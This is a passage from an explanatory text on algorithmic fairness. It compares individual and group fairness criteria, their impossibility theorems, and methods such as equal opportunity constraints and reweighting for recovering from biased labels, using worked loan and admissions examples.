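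If the outcomes differ, the next step is to look for a measurement u that explains the difference, such as cystatin C for the kidneys. If people with the same x and u have the same outcomes in both groups, the equation no longer needs the group term. Using u also improves estimates for people who differ from their group's average, such as a Black patient with little muscle.

Researchers should also test a group term on people outside the original studies. The 2009 race term was estimated largely from data on African Americans, and studies in several African countries found that kidney estimates were more accurate without it. Whatever raised creatinine among the Black participants in the American studies was therefore not common to all Black people. Even a term that passes these tests can be controversial, because people disagree about whether more accurate predictions justify treating groups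 differently.

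## Who counts as similar, and whether individual and group fairness conflict

People can agree on every fact about a kidney equation or a risk score and still disagree about whether it is fair, because they disagree about which people it should treat alike. Machine learning researchers often present this as a conflict between individual fairness, which compares how people are treated, and group fairness, which compares rates across groups. When groups have different base rates, satisfying one can seem to require giving up the other.

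### One cutoff or two

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans. A model scores each applicant, and the scores are calibrated within both groups, so 60 percent of the people in each group with a score of 0.6 would repay.

| Score | Applicants in a | Applicants in b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 20 |
| Would repay, all scores | 62 | 50 |

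A lender that approves everyone with a score of at least 0.6 lends to 70 percent of group a and 50 percent of group b. To reach demographic parity at 50 percent, it must raise the cutoff for group a to 0.8 and keep it at 0.6 for group b. It then rejects the 20 people in a who scored 0.6 and approves all 30 people in b with the same score. If people with equal scores count as similar, this violates individual fairness.

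Only the rejected applicants are worse off. A lender with money for exactly 100 loans would do best to approve the 70 people who scored 0.8 and any 30 of those who scored 0.6, and 74 borrowers would repay. The two cutoffs give all 30 of the remaining loans to group b, whereas a lottery would give everyone who scored 0.6 a 60 percent chance.

Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, give a general version of the argument. Suppose a company keeps its model but changes the predictions as little as possible to make them independent of group. If the predictions originally differed between groups, the change has to depend on group, so two people with the same features and the same original prediction can end up with different predictions.

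This argument does not apply to a rule that ignores the scores. If the lender tosses a coin for every applicant, it satisfies both kinds of fairness, but only 56 of every 100 borrowers repay. Parity here requires the chance of approval at a score of 0.8 to equal the average of the chances at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Under a sensible rule based on the score alone, a higher score never lowers anyone's chance, so the rule can achieve parity only if all four chances are the same.

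The formula for individual fairness also rules out the single cutoff. People who score 0.4 and 0.6 are 0.2 apart, so their chances of approval may differ by at most 20 percentage points, but the cutoff rejects one and approves the other. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) prove in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* that any rule that gives definite answers has this problem, unless it gives everyone the same answer or no two similar people fall on opposite sides of the line. A lender that follows the formula therefore has to use chance, for instance by approving each applicant with a probability equal to their score.

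### Who sets the distance

The example measures similarity by the score, but the formula allows any distance. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the distance or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and did not trust the company making the decisions to choose it. The same distance can serve companies with different aims, such as one advertiser looking for people with good credit and another looking for people with poor credit.

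They wanted such a distance because demographic parity permits treatment they considered blatantly unfair. An employer could interview equal shares of two groups but choose the minority candidates carelessly, then cite their poor results as a reason not to hire from that group. Parity can also fail when an employer doesn't know where to find talent. Suppose the most talented students in one group go into engineering and those in the other go into finance. An employer who recruits only from finance can hire equal shares of both groups and still miss the best people in the first. A fair distance would have to consider group here, because the same degree indicates different levels of talent in each.

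Dwork and colleagues also worked out when individual fairness leads to parity by itself. The answer depends on the earthmover distance between the groups, which is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for their distribution to match the other's. If no two people are more than 1 apart, this distance is the largest difference in approval rates that any individually fair rule can produce. In the loan example the distance is 0.12, and approving each person with a probability equal to their score produces exactly this gap, with approval rates of 62 and 50 percent.

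When the groups are far apart, individual fairness allows a large gap in approval rates. Dwork and colleagues suggest two ways to obtain parity in this case. The first keeps the formula for pairs within each group and relaxes it for pairs from different groups, while keeping the violations small on average. They say this makes sense if information about the distance between groups is less reliable than information about distances within them. The second changes the distance so that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest members of the other group, on the grounds that unequal access to resources may have left some people's potential undeveloped.

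### Two assumptions about what the features show

Changing the distance in this way implies that the recorded features misrepresent people. Friedler and colleagues therefore separate the qualities that matter for a decision from the observed features. An admissions office may care about grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal, but have only a questionnaire score. The office wants to treat people with similar grit alike, but it can do this directly only for people with similar scores.

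They describe two assumptions that could bridge the difference.

- *What you see is what you get*: the distance between two people's features is nearly the same as the distance between their qualities.
- *We're all equal*: the qualities have nearly the same distribution in every group.

The second assumption can be a factual claim or a decision to act as if it were true. For example, someone may accept that one group is less well prepared for college, but believe that bad schools caused this and that applicants should not suffer for it.

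Each assumption supports a different kind of rule. If the features are faithful, a rule that treats people with similar features similarly also treats people with similar qualities similarly, apart from small errors that add up. If the groups are equal, a rule that gives them the same distribution of decisions doesn't distort their relative positions. But if the groups differ, that rule gives members of the better-qualified group worse decisions than less qualified people in the other group.

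Friedler and colleagues are mainly worried about features that distort differences between groups more than differences within them. They cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college entrance test, worked differently for African American students. They treat purely random error as manageable with standard techniques under the first assumption. The regression formula shows that this approach needs care when groups have different averages.

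### Which criterion each assumption supports

Yeom and Tschantz apply the same two assumptions to labels. Their principle is that predictions should not differ between groups by more than the true labels do, so they test whether a fairness criterion prevents this amplification. They also require that a model that predicts every true label correctly should satisfy the criterion.

| Assumption | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
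|---|---|---|
| Groups have equal true base rates | Prevents amplification, and a perfect model passes | Can allow amplification if the records are biased |
| Recorded labels are the true labels | Prevents amplification, but a perfect model fails if base rates differ | Prevents amplification, and a perfect model passes |

Suppose half of each group is truly suitable, but biased managers have recorded 60 percent of group a and 40 percent of group b as suitable. A model that exactly reproduces the records satisfies equalized odds against them, but its selection rates differ by 20 percentage points even though the groups are equally suitable. Suppose instead that the records are right, so the true base rates are 60 and 40 percent. A model that satisfies demographic parity can then be at most 90 percent accurate, averaged over the two groups, because its average error rate must be at least half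 the gap in base rates.

Yeom and Tschantz think neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. They propose a compromise that treats a share α of the recorded gap as real and allows a model's gap to be no larger than that share. If a quarter of the 20-point gap were real, a model's approval rates could differ by up to 5 points. Setting α too low reduces accuracy, and setting it too high leaves some of the bias in the model's decisions. A company can't determine α from the records alone, so it needs outside evidence, such as the direct measurements of kidney function that researchers used to test the race term.

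Even the right α doesn't guarantee a fair model. Yeom and Tschantz describe a model that classifies everyone in one group correctly and everyone in the other incorrectly. If half of each group is suitable, the model approves half of each group, so it doesn't amplify any disparity between them.

### Is the conflict only about assumptions?

Binns (2020) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the two kinds of fairness don't conflict in principle. Suppose an admissions board concludes that adversity lowers the SAT scores of applicants from one group by an average of 100 points. It can then treat an applicant from that group with 1500 points as similar to an applicant from the other group with 1600. An individually fair rule that uses this measure of similarity favours the disadvantaged group, as demographic parity does. If the board instead attributes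 the difference in scores to personal choices, it can compare raw scores or use a group criterion that allows different base rates.

| Explanation of the disparity | Individual criterion | Group criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Compare raw scores | Calibration within groups |
| Unjust structures | Compare scores adjusted for group | Demographic parity |

On this view, the conflict is between the rows of the table, not its columns. Binns describes a bank whose clerks were more lenient about late payments by men. A man who loses a loan to a woman with a worse payment record may say that the bank has sacrificed individual fairness to group fairness. But his real disagreement with the bank is about what the records mean. If the bank is right about its clerks, the woman's record understates her reliability, and the two applicants are more alike than their records suggest.

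This explains the case of the two cutoffs well, since anyone who objects to them has assumed that a score of 0.6 means the same in both groups. But agreement about the facts doesn't always remove the conflict. Suppose everyone accepts that adversity accounts for half of the difference in test scores between the groups and that the other half is real. Adjusting the distance for adversity still leaves the groups apart, so demographic parity requires the board to treat some people differently even though they are similar under the adjusted distance.

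The rows also combine two cases. An unjust structure may have distorted a person's record, or it may have made the person poorer and truly less likely to repay. In the second case the score is accurate, and the question is who should bear the burden of an injustice that the lender did not cause. Friedler and colleagues' second reading of group equality allows for this case, but we cannot settle that question by measuring repayment better.

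Calibration also does not guarantee equal treatment for people with equal raw scores. In the earlier case of unequal labels, a calibrated score that used group membership assigned 0.75 to people with high raw scores in one group and 0.55 to those in the other.

### Can similar treatment define fairness?

Binns accepts individual fairness as one way to express a view about justice. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher objects to the stronger claim that it defines fairness.

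A college that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, but students who could have succeeded there have reason to complain. The same is true if the makers of a risk score raise everyone's score by the same amount without justification. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, replies that such rules need not be discriminatory, because they don't put any group at a relative disadvantage. This defends individual fairness as a test for discrimination, but not as a definition of fairness.

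Fleisher's more fundamental objection is that choosing a distance requires moral judgement. Two universities might both consider race in admissions. One favours white applicants because racism on its campus makes them more likely to succeed there. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so that a Black applicant with 1250 points counts as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each university can construct a distance under which it satisfies the formula. To say that only one distance is acceptable, we have to judge which uses of race are fair, even though the formula was meant to determine this.

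Fleisher considers the reply that a distance is still a useful way to combine moral judgements people have already made. Once they have agreed on some comparisons, they can use it to find decisions inconsistent with them. Fleisher finds this promising, but doubts that every task has a single distance to find, because some values have no common measure. Suppose an admissions officer can't decide between an applicant with great artistic promise and one with a record of public service. If the two were equal in merit, a slightly better essay from one should settle the matter. Often it doesn't, which suggests that the officer isn't comparing amounts on one scale.

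### Satisfying the formula while harming a group

Räz shows that somebody can change a model's scores to hurt a group without violating individual fairness. Its formula limits only how far apart people's predictions are, so a model that satisfies it still satisfies it after any change that moves no two people's predictions further apart.

One such change flattens part of the scale. Everyone with a score between 0.4 and 0.5 gets 0.4, and everyone above 0.5 loses 0.1, so no two people's scores move further apart. Suppose each group has 100 members, 20 of them above 0.5. Group b has another 40 members between 0.4 and 0.5, and group a has another 10, with an average score of 0.45 in both cases. The change lowers group b's overall average by 0.040 and group a's by 0.025.

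Another change reverses the order of scores between 0.5 and 0.6. Each score x in that range becomes 1 − x, so 0.5 stays the same and 0.6 becomes 0.4. Scores above 0.6 drop by 0.2. Someone who had 0.6 now ranks below someone who had 0.5, although no two scores are further apart than before. If many of a group's good candidates were in that range, the manipulator has put worse candidates ahead of them.

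These methods work only when the groups have different distributions of scores, and they lower many other people's scores too. An auditor who compares the old and new rankings will notice the reversal but may miss the flattening, because it never puts a lower scorer ahead of a higher one. Comparing the groups' average scores before and after could reveal either, so Räz concludes that individual fairness can't replace a check on group rates.

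A company can cheat more simply through its choice of distance. If the features include a photograph or a DNA sequence, no two people have the same features. The company can then declare everyone to be at the maximum distance from everyone else, and any set of predictions satisfies the formula, including one that rejects all of group b. Binns had argued that individual fairness never truly treats people as individuals, because it gives the same result to everyone with the same features. Räz answers that it can treat them as individuals if there are enough features, but in this extreme case it no longer restricts the model.

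### What a rejected applicant could prove

Despite these weaknesses, individual fairness has an advantage for people who want to challenge a decision. In *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue that fairness always involves a comparison. If a university rejects an applicant who later graduates with distinction elsewhere, it may only have made a mistake. The applicant has a better claim of unfairness if the university accepted a classmate with lower grades.

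They propose that a criterion is individual if every violation can be shown by a small set of people, whatever the model decided about everyone else. Two people are enough for the formula of Dwork and colleagues. No fixed number is enough for demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds, because decisions about others can always restore the balance. In the loan example, the 20 applicants in group a who scored 0.6 can each point to someone in group b with the same score who did better. Under the single cutoff, no member of group b can point to a similar person in group a who did better, even though group b's approval rate is 20 points lower.

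This kind of proof works only if the lender and the two people agree on how far apart the two people are. If the lender uses a lottery, the two people also need to know their chances, since applicants with equal chances can get different outcomes.

The original formula also doesn't identify which of two people was treated worse, and Ben-David and colleagues think an individual criterion should. In their example, a company accepts one of several similar applicants and rejects the rest. All the rejected applicants have a valid complaint, but the easiest way to satisfy the formula is to reject the accepted applicant too, which harms one person and helps nobody. They suggest counting how many people in each group have evidence of mistreatment, which would connect individual complaints with differences between groups.

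### When features have no meaning apart from the group

All these positions assume that we can describe people's features separately from their group and then compare people on those features. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, deny this for groups such as the sexes. They discuss a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university admitted 44 percent of men and 35 percent of women. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments with more applicants per place, and it disappeared within departments.

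Judea Pearl, who developed an influential theory of causation, represents the case with arrows from sex to choice of department, from department to admission, and directly from sex to admission. The direct arrow stands for discrimination. To measure it, an analyst imagines changing an applicant's sex while holding the department fixed. This requires each arrow to represent a separate mechanism that can be changed without affecting the others.

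Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that many supposed effects of sex are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a given society. If a society regards some academic subjects as women's subjects, that is part of the social meaning of being a woman. An analyst who holds such things fixed removes part of what being a woman consists of, and so doesn't isolate its effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to first set out what makes up a group, then debate which ways of acting on it are wrong.

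The objection is strongest where a feature clearly means something different in each group. A woman who took maternity leave and a man with the same number of days worked have the same entry in a file, but it would be odd to call their work histories the same. The objection casts doubt on the assumption, made in every audit of this kind, that people with the same features are similar, though the conditional label gap can still be calculated.

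Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend their criticism to most interpretations of experiments with CVs. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger (2022) has argued that such experiments change a signal of race rather than race itself. An employer can receive the same CV under the name Emily or Lakisha, so the difference in callbacks is an effect of the name.

Others accept that features and groups can be separated but deny that a fair model should always ignore the group. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Angelina Wang, Michelle Phan and colleagues point out that US draft law applies only to men, so a correct answer about it has to distinguish the sexes. They also argue that calling Muslims terrorists can do more harm than calling girls terrorists, so a fair filter might treat these otherwise identical insults differently.

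One study tested ten language models on about 16,000 questions and found that methods for reducing bias could make models worse at recognising relevant differences between groups. The test also penalises models that distinguish groups without good reason. It separates questions with factual answers from those that depend on values. A law or a medical reference range can settle a factual question, but people who disagree about which insults are worse may need to debate the standard before they can score the model.

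### Asking people which pairs to treat alike

If similarity depends on moral judgement, researchers can ask people for their judgements. Christopher Jung and colleagues did this in *Eliciting and Enforcing Subjective Individual Fairness* (2019). They showed 43 students 50 pairs each of criminal defendants from the COMPAS data and asked whether the two people in each pair should receive equal treatment. The students saw the defendants' features but not whether they had reoffended, and received no guidance on what fairness meant.

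The students asked for equal treatment in 1,432 cases, about two-thirds of their answers. Jung and colleagues then trained models to follow each student's answers as far as possible. The loss of accuracy varied considerably between students, so the resulting model can depend heavily on who judges. Their method doesn't require the answers to fit any distance measure, which partly addresses Fleisher's worry that no single scale exists.

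Florian Dorner and colleagues found more agreement in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2023). They generated 720 pairs of online comments that differed mainly in the group they mentioned, such as Christians or Muslims, and asked nine crowd workers per pair whether it would be unfair for a toxicity filter to treat the two comments differently. About 85 percent of the answers were yes, and a majority of workers said yes for about 96 percent of the pairs.

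Carelessness probably does not explain all of the remaining disagreement. If every worker had the same 15 percent chance of dissenting on every pair, a majority would have dissented on fewer than 1 pair in 100, but a majority dissented on 4 in 100. Some pairs therefore seem to have been controversial, as we would expect if the same insult can harm some groups more than others.

The two studies don't show that people agree more about comments than about defendants. Dorner and colleagues constructed their pairs to be alike, whereas Jung and colleagues drew theirs at random, so paired defendants could differ in age, criminal record and other ways at once. Agreement also doesn't prove fairness. Fleisher warns that people who judge similarity, like labellers, may share a prejudice.

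### Group criteria that exclude each other

Choosing group fairness over individual fairness doesn't avoid conflict, because the group criteria also exclude each other. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues about calibrated scores has a short proof. If a score is calibrated, its average in each group equals the group's base rate, p. Suppose people with a positive label have the same average score, s₁, in both groups, and people with a negative label have the same average score, s₀. Then in each group

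p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀ = p

which rearranges, unless s₁ is 1, to

s₀ / (1 − s₁) = p / (1 − p)

The left side is the same for both groups, so the right side must be too. The base rates must therefore be equal, unless prediction is perfect (s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0).

Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result for yes-or-no predictions in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). It concerns *predictive parity*, which means that positive predictions are correct equally often in both groups. Let v be the share of positive predictions that are correct and t the share of people with a positive label whom the model identifies. The share of people with a negative label who wrongly receive a positive prediction is then

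p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × t

Suppose two groups have base rates of 60 and 40 percent, and that in each group 75 percent of the model's positive predictions are correct and the model identifies 75 percent of the actual positives. The model then wrongly gives a positive prediction to 37.5 percent of the negatives in the first group and 16.7 percent in the second. The dispute over COMPAS had this form. Because the recorded base rates differed, no imperfect score could have fully satisfied both ProPublica and its critics.

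Researchers disagree about which fairness criterion to give up. Yeom and Tschantz reject predictive parity as a test for discrimination because a model can satisfy it while giving positive predictions to nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in the other. They also report the opposing argument of Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, who think the best rule is a single threshold on accurate risk scores, although it generally violates equalized odds.

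The theorems apply to whichever label the auditor uses, so they also depend on the assumptions about observation. If the recorded base rates are accurate and unequal, the conflict is real. If biased labelling caused the difference in base rates, the conflict can disappear when an auditor uses the true labels, as it did in the case of unequal labels.

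## What theorems say about learning from such labels

In the earlier example, people have the same features, but 50 percent of those in group a and 40 percent of those in group b have positive labels. If half of these people are in each group, a model trained without group membership gives them all a score of 0.45. A model that uses group membership gives 0.50 to people in a and 0.40 to people in b.

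| Model | Error if the gap is bias | Error if the gap is real |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores group | 5 points too low in both groups | 5 points too low in a, 5 too high in b |
| Uses group | None in a, 10 points too low in b | None |

If the gap is due to bias, both models are off by 5 points on average, but the model that uses group membership is wrong only for group b.

An auditor who checks the models against the recorded labels gets the same results under either explanation. The model that ignores group gives people with the same features the same score. Its average score is 0.45 in each group, among people with positive labels and among people with negative labels, so it satisfies the versions of demographic parity and equalized odds that compare average scores. It fails calibration within groups because a score of 0.45 corresponds to 50 percent positive labels in a and 40 percent in b. The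 model that uses group passes calibration and fails the other tests. If the managers were biased, this model reproduces their bias because it is calibrated to the labels they gave.

Yes-or-no decisions can widen the difference. With a cutoff of 0.42, the first model accepts all these people, while the second accepts everyone in group a and nobody in group b.

### How a partial bias can exclude a whole group

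*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies whether adding a fairness criterion to training can undo this kind of damage. Its model of biased labels has four parts.

1. A share r of the population belongs to group b and the rest to group a. (Here r no longer stands for reliability.)
2. Each group has its own Bayes optimal classifier, and the two may differ. Both classifiers accept the same share of their group, π.
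3. The true label matches the classifier's answer with probability 1 − η and is the opposite with probability η, which is below one half and the same for everyone. This noise reflects what the features can't predict, so it isn't a labelling mistake.
4. The recorded labels in group a are correct. In group b, each truly positive person has a negative recorded label with probability v, whatever their features. Truly negative people have correct labels.

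Both groups therefore have the same true base rate, π(1 − η) + (1 − π)η. Blum and Stangl also assume unlimited data and a model that can use group membership.

Among the people in group b whom the best classifier would accept, a share 1 − η are truly positive, and a share 1 − v of those keep their positive label, so a share (1 − η)(1 − v) of these people are labelled positive. Once this share falls below one half, a model makes fewer errors on the recorded labels by rejecting them all. It already rejects everyone else in b, so it then rejects the whole group.

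With η = 0.2 and v = 0.4, the rate is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The managers missed 40 percent of the suitable people in b, but a model trained on their labels misses all of them. The next table shows 100 members of b when the best classifier accepts half of each group.

| Members of b | Truly positive | Truly negative | Recorded positive | Recorded negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 whom the best classifier accepts | 40 | 10 | 24 | 26 |
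| 50 whom it rejects | 10 | 40 | 6 | 44 |

Accepting the first 50 produces 26 recorded errors and rejecting them produces 24, so a difference of two labels decides the outcome for the whole group.

### Why equal opportunity can recover the best classifier

The example also includes 100 members of group a, whose labels are correct, and the classifier must satisfy equal opportunity on the recorded labels. This means it must accept the same share of recorded positives in each group. Training must find the classifier with the fewest recorded errors among those that meet this requirement.

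The best classifier passes this test because it accepts 80 percent of the recorded positives in each group (40 of 50 in a and 24 of 30 in b). The managers' mistakes don't change this rate because they removed the same proportion of positives above the classifier's cutoff as below it. A model that rejects everyone in b fails the test unless it also rejects everyone in a.

| Rule | Recorded positives accepted, a and b | Recorded errors | True errors |
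|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier in both groups | 80% and 80% | 52 | 40 |
| Best classifier in a, reject all of b | 80% and 0% | 50 | 70 |
| Reject everyone | 0% and 0% | 80 | 100 |

Without the fairness criterion, the second rule is best, with two fewer recorded errors than the first. The criterion excludes the second rule, and of the remaining two, the first makes far fewer recorded errors. The third rule rejects the people above the cutoff, which avoids two recorded errors in b but adds 30 in a, where the labels are reliable.

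Blum and Stangl prove that no other rule that satisfies the criterion does better, provided an inequality holds. When the only problem is negative labels on true positives, it simplifies to

1 − 2η > 2rv(1 − η)

With equal groups and η = 0.2, training with the criterion recovers the best classifier as long as v, the share of positives missed in b, is below 0.75. Ordinary training fails once v exceeds 0.375. More generally, the criterion multiplies the limit on v by 1/r, where r is b's share of the population, so the limit doubles when the groups are equal in size and triples when b makes up a third of the population. With b at a third and η still 0.2, training with the criterion recovers the best classifier even if the managers missed nearly every suitable person in b.

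If the inequality fails, the criterion makes matters worse for group a. With equal groups, η = 0.2 and v = 0.8, the best classifier produces 64 recorded errors and rejecting everyone produces 60, so training with equal opportunity would reject everyone in both groups.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the managers' mistakes are unrelated to the features. Suppose they still made 20 mistakes in b, but only among people above the cutoff. The best classifier would then accept 20 of the 30 recorded positives in b, or 67 percent, compared with 80 percent in a. It would fail equal opportunity, so training could not select it.

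Equal base rates matter for a similar reason. If the most accurate classifier accepted only 30 percent of group b, it would identify 63 percent of b's actual positives. Equal opportunity would then rule out that classifier, even if the labels were perfect.

Blum and Stangl remark that none of this is necessary if the same classifier is best for both groups. The company can then train on group a alone and apply the resulting classifier to group b. This applies to the opening example if the managers were biased and the true rates in the two groups are equal, because the 50 percent rate in group a is then right for both.

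The recovery theorem is therefore most useful when the same features mean different things in different groups, as with days worked and maternity leave. Training on group a alone also requires enough people in a with the features common in b. And the company has to know that one rule fits both groups, which it can't assume while it is unsure whether the gap is real.

### Other fairness criteria

Equalized odds also requires equal acceptance rates among people with negative labels. In the example, the best classifier accepts 10 of a's 50 recorded negatives, or 20 percent, and 26 of b's 70, or 37 percent. The rate is higher in b because 16 of those 26 are suitable people whom the managers mislabelled. The best classifier therefore fails equalized odds on the recorded labels, although it satisfies the criterion on the true ones.

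Blum and Stangl also consider datasets from which some of b's positives are missing. If they are missing at random, acceptance rates among the remaining positives and negatives stay the same. Equalized odds can therefore recover the best classifier under the same condition as equal opportunity.

Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates across groups, which rules out the best classifier in that setting. Suppose the features predict perfectly and half of each group is positive, but half of b's positives are missing from the data. Of every 100 people in b, 75 remain, and 25 of them are positive. The best classifier therefore accepts a third of the people left in b and half of those in a.

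Blum and Stangl describe demographic parity as inadequate for mislabelled positives too, but their counterexample relies on people missing from the data. If the labels are wrong but nobody is missing, the best classifier still accepts half of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. The alternatives are also the same as under equal opportunity, since a model that rejects all of b must reject all of a. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive a condition for recovery with demographic parity. For mislabelled positives alone, that condition reduces to the inequality given above.

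Sharma and Deshpande's condition also holds in the example with missing people. This seems to contradict Blum and Stangl, but Sharma and Deshpande's derivation averages acceptance rates over the original group, including the people missing from the records. A company that has only the remaining records can't calculate that average.

The simplest alternative to a fairness criterion is to give b's recorded positives more weight until they make up the same share of the group's total weight as in a. In the example, b has 30 recorded positives and 70 recorded negatives, so each positive needs a weight of 70/30, or about 2.33. Above the cutoff, the 24 positives then count as 56, against 26 negatives. Below it, the 6 positives count as 14, against 44 negatives. Ordinary training on the weighted data therefore correctly accepts people above the cutoff and rejects those below it. Blum and Stangl prove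 that this method works for every v below 1, including values at which equal opportunity fails.

Weighting fails when two distortions offset each other in the share of positive labels. In one of Blum and Stangl's examples, 30 of 120 people in group b are truly positive, but 60 of the 90 negatives are missing from the records and half of the positives are labelled negative. The records then contain 15 positive labels among 60 people. This is still a quarter, the correct share, so the method changes nothing. Yet the 30 truly positive people now have 15 positive and 15 negative labels, and one more wrong label among them would lead a model to reject them all.

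| Method | Some of b's positives have negative labels | Some of b's positives are missing | Both problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Can recover | Can recover | Can recover |
| Equalized odds | Fails | Can recover | Fails |
| Demographic parity | Can recover | Fails | Fails |
| Weighting b's positives | Recovers | Recovers | Can fail |

"Can recover" means the method succeeds if the noise, the bias and group b's share of the population satisfy the relevant inequality. For equal opportunity with both problems, the inequality holds for any amount of bias if group b is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third.

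### Less tidy populations

In Blum and Stangl's model, everyone has either a high or a low chance of a positive label. Sharma and Deshpande relax this in several ways, first by letting the noise vary from person to person, up to a limit below one half. The original conditions are still sufficient, with this limit in place of η, as long as the best classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the true labels.

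Equal base rates and equal acceptance rates don't guarantee equal opportunity, although the paper treats them as sufficient. Suppose each classifier accepts half of its group, and the noise is 0.2 in group a and 0.1 in group b. Both groups then have a base rate of 50 percent, but the classifiers identify 80 percent of a's positives and 90 percent of b's. Anyone applying the theorem needs to check equal opportunity separately, which requires some true labels.

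Another version of the theorem allows any distribution of true chances but compares the trained model with a classifier that may abstain. If an abstention counts as 0.2 of an error, the best such classifier accepts people with at least an 80 percent chance of being positive, rejects those with at most a 20 percent chance, and abstains on the rest. If this classifier satisfies equal opportunity among the people it classifies, then under the same conditions as before, a model trained with equal opportunity on the biased labels makes the same decisions about all of those people. The theorem does not cover the people in the middle, including those in the opening example, whose true chance is 40 or 50 percent.

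A third result applies to any kind of model, including those, such as linear rules, that may be too inflexible to represent the best classifier. It requires the best available model to satisfy equal opportunity and to remain the best under any distortion of the label probabilities up to size ε. If the only errors are mislabelled positives, recovery is guaranteed when v is at most ε/r. For example, if ε is 0.05 and group b makes up a fifth of the population, recovery is guaranteed even if the managers missed up to a quarter of the positives.

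Sharma and Deshpande also consider data that pass through several biased stages. If each manager in a sequence gives negative labels to 40 percent of the remaining positives in b, 36 percent of the original positives keep a positive label after two managers and 22 percent after three. In the example with equal groups and η = 0.2, equal opportunity recovers the best classifier after two stages but not after three, because v then exceeds 0.75.

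### Reweighting towards an assumed truth

Jiang and Nachum derive their training weights from two assumptions: that the true labels satisfy a fairness criterion, and that the recorded ones are as close to them as the bias allows. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The true probability of each label is then proportional to

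recorded probability × exp(Σ λₖcₖ(x, y))

Each cₖ expresses a fairness requirement as a number for a person with features x and label y, and λₖ is the strength of the corresponding correction. For demographic parity, the algorithm gives each protected group a multiplier w = exp(λ). A person in the group with a positive label gets a weight of w / (1 + w), and one with a negative label gets 1 / (1 + w).

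In the opening example, w must be 1.5 to raise group b's share of positive labels from 40 to 50 percent. Positive labels then have a weight of 0.6 and negative labels 0.4. Since 40 × 0.6 equals 60 × 0.4, the weighted data are half positive.

To find the multipliers, the algorithm trains a model, raises λ for any protected group with a below-average rate of positive predictions, lowers λ for any with an above-average rate, and trains again. It doesn't change any labels. Jiang and Nachum consider this a legal advantage, because a court might regard training on altered labels as training on falsified data.

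They prove that training on the weighted data is equivalent to training on the true labels, except that each combination of features may appear more or less often. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible model approaches the true probabilities as the data grow, but the guaranteed rate is very slow when there are many features. With ten features, halving the error bound takes about 17 million times as much data. The rate improves if the features vary together in only a few ways.

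Both proofs assume the correct multipliers, but demographic parity doesn't determine them. If only b counts as a protected group, the algorithm raises b's rate to 50 percent and leaves a's unchanged. If both groups count as protected, it raises b's rate and lowers a's until both are about 45 percent. Equal rates of 50, 45 or 40 percent would all satisfy parity, so the company can't use it to find out whether the managers were too harsh on b or too lenient towards a.

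The assumed form of the bias matters too. If the managers missed a fifth of b's positives whatever their features, people with a true rate of 50 percent have a recorded rate of 40, and people with a true rate of 90 percent have a recorded rate of 72. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 corrects the first rate exactly but raises the second only to 79 percent. The order of the scores stays the same, so this error matters less for accepting or rejecting people than for setting a loan's interest rate according to the probability of repayment.

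### When some positive labels are wrong

Equal opportunity worked in Blum and Stangl's model because every recorded positive in group b was a true positive. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* proves that enforcing the same criterion can severely harm a model when the labels include both false positives and false negatives.

The theorem concerns two groups that are identical except for their recorded labels. Group a's labels are correct, while in group b every label has the same chance of being wrong. The company trains one classifier for both groups without using group membership. Let T be the share of true positives it accepts, F the share of true negatives it accepts, and c the share of b's recorded positives who are truly positive. An auditor of group b then finds that the classifier accepts this share of the recorded positives:

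c × T + (1 − c) × F

In group a the corresponding share is simply T. Equal opportunity on the recorded labels requires the two to be equal, which gives

(1 − c) × (T − F) = 0

Some of b's positive labels are wrong, so c is below 1 and T must equal F. The classifier then accepts suitable and unsuitable people equally often, so it is no better than selecting people at random.

Suppose half of each group is truly positive and 30 percent of b's labels are wrong. A classifier accepts 80 percent of true positives and 20 percent of true negatives in both groups. Judged by these labels, it seems to accept only 62 percent of the positives in b (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20), so an auditor would conclude that it discriminates against b even though it treats both groups identically. Ordinary training would often have done well here, because people in b with an 80 percent chance of being positive still have positive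 labels more than half the time (62 percent).

A model that uses group membership can apply a different rule to each group. It could accept more people in b, or fewer in a, until the recorded rates match. This avoids the coin toss but treats the groups unequally where equal treatment was correct.

If the errors go in only one direction, it makes sense to compare predictions among people whose label is still reliable. For example, police might wrongly arrest some innocent people in group b but never miss an offender, so every clean record is correct. If the errors don't depend on the features, comparing predictions among people with clean records gives the same result as comparing them among everyone who committed no offence. Equal opportunity would be distorted because it compares people with recorded arrests, some of whom are innocent.

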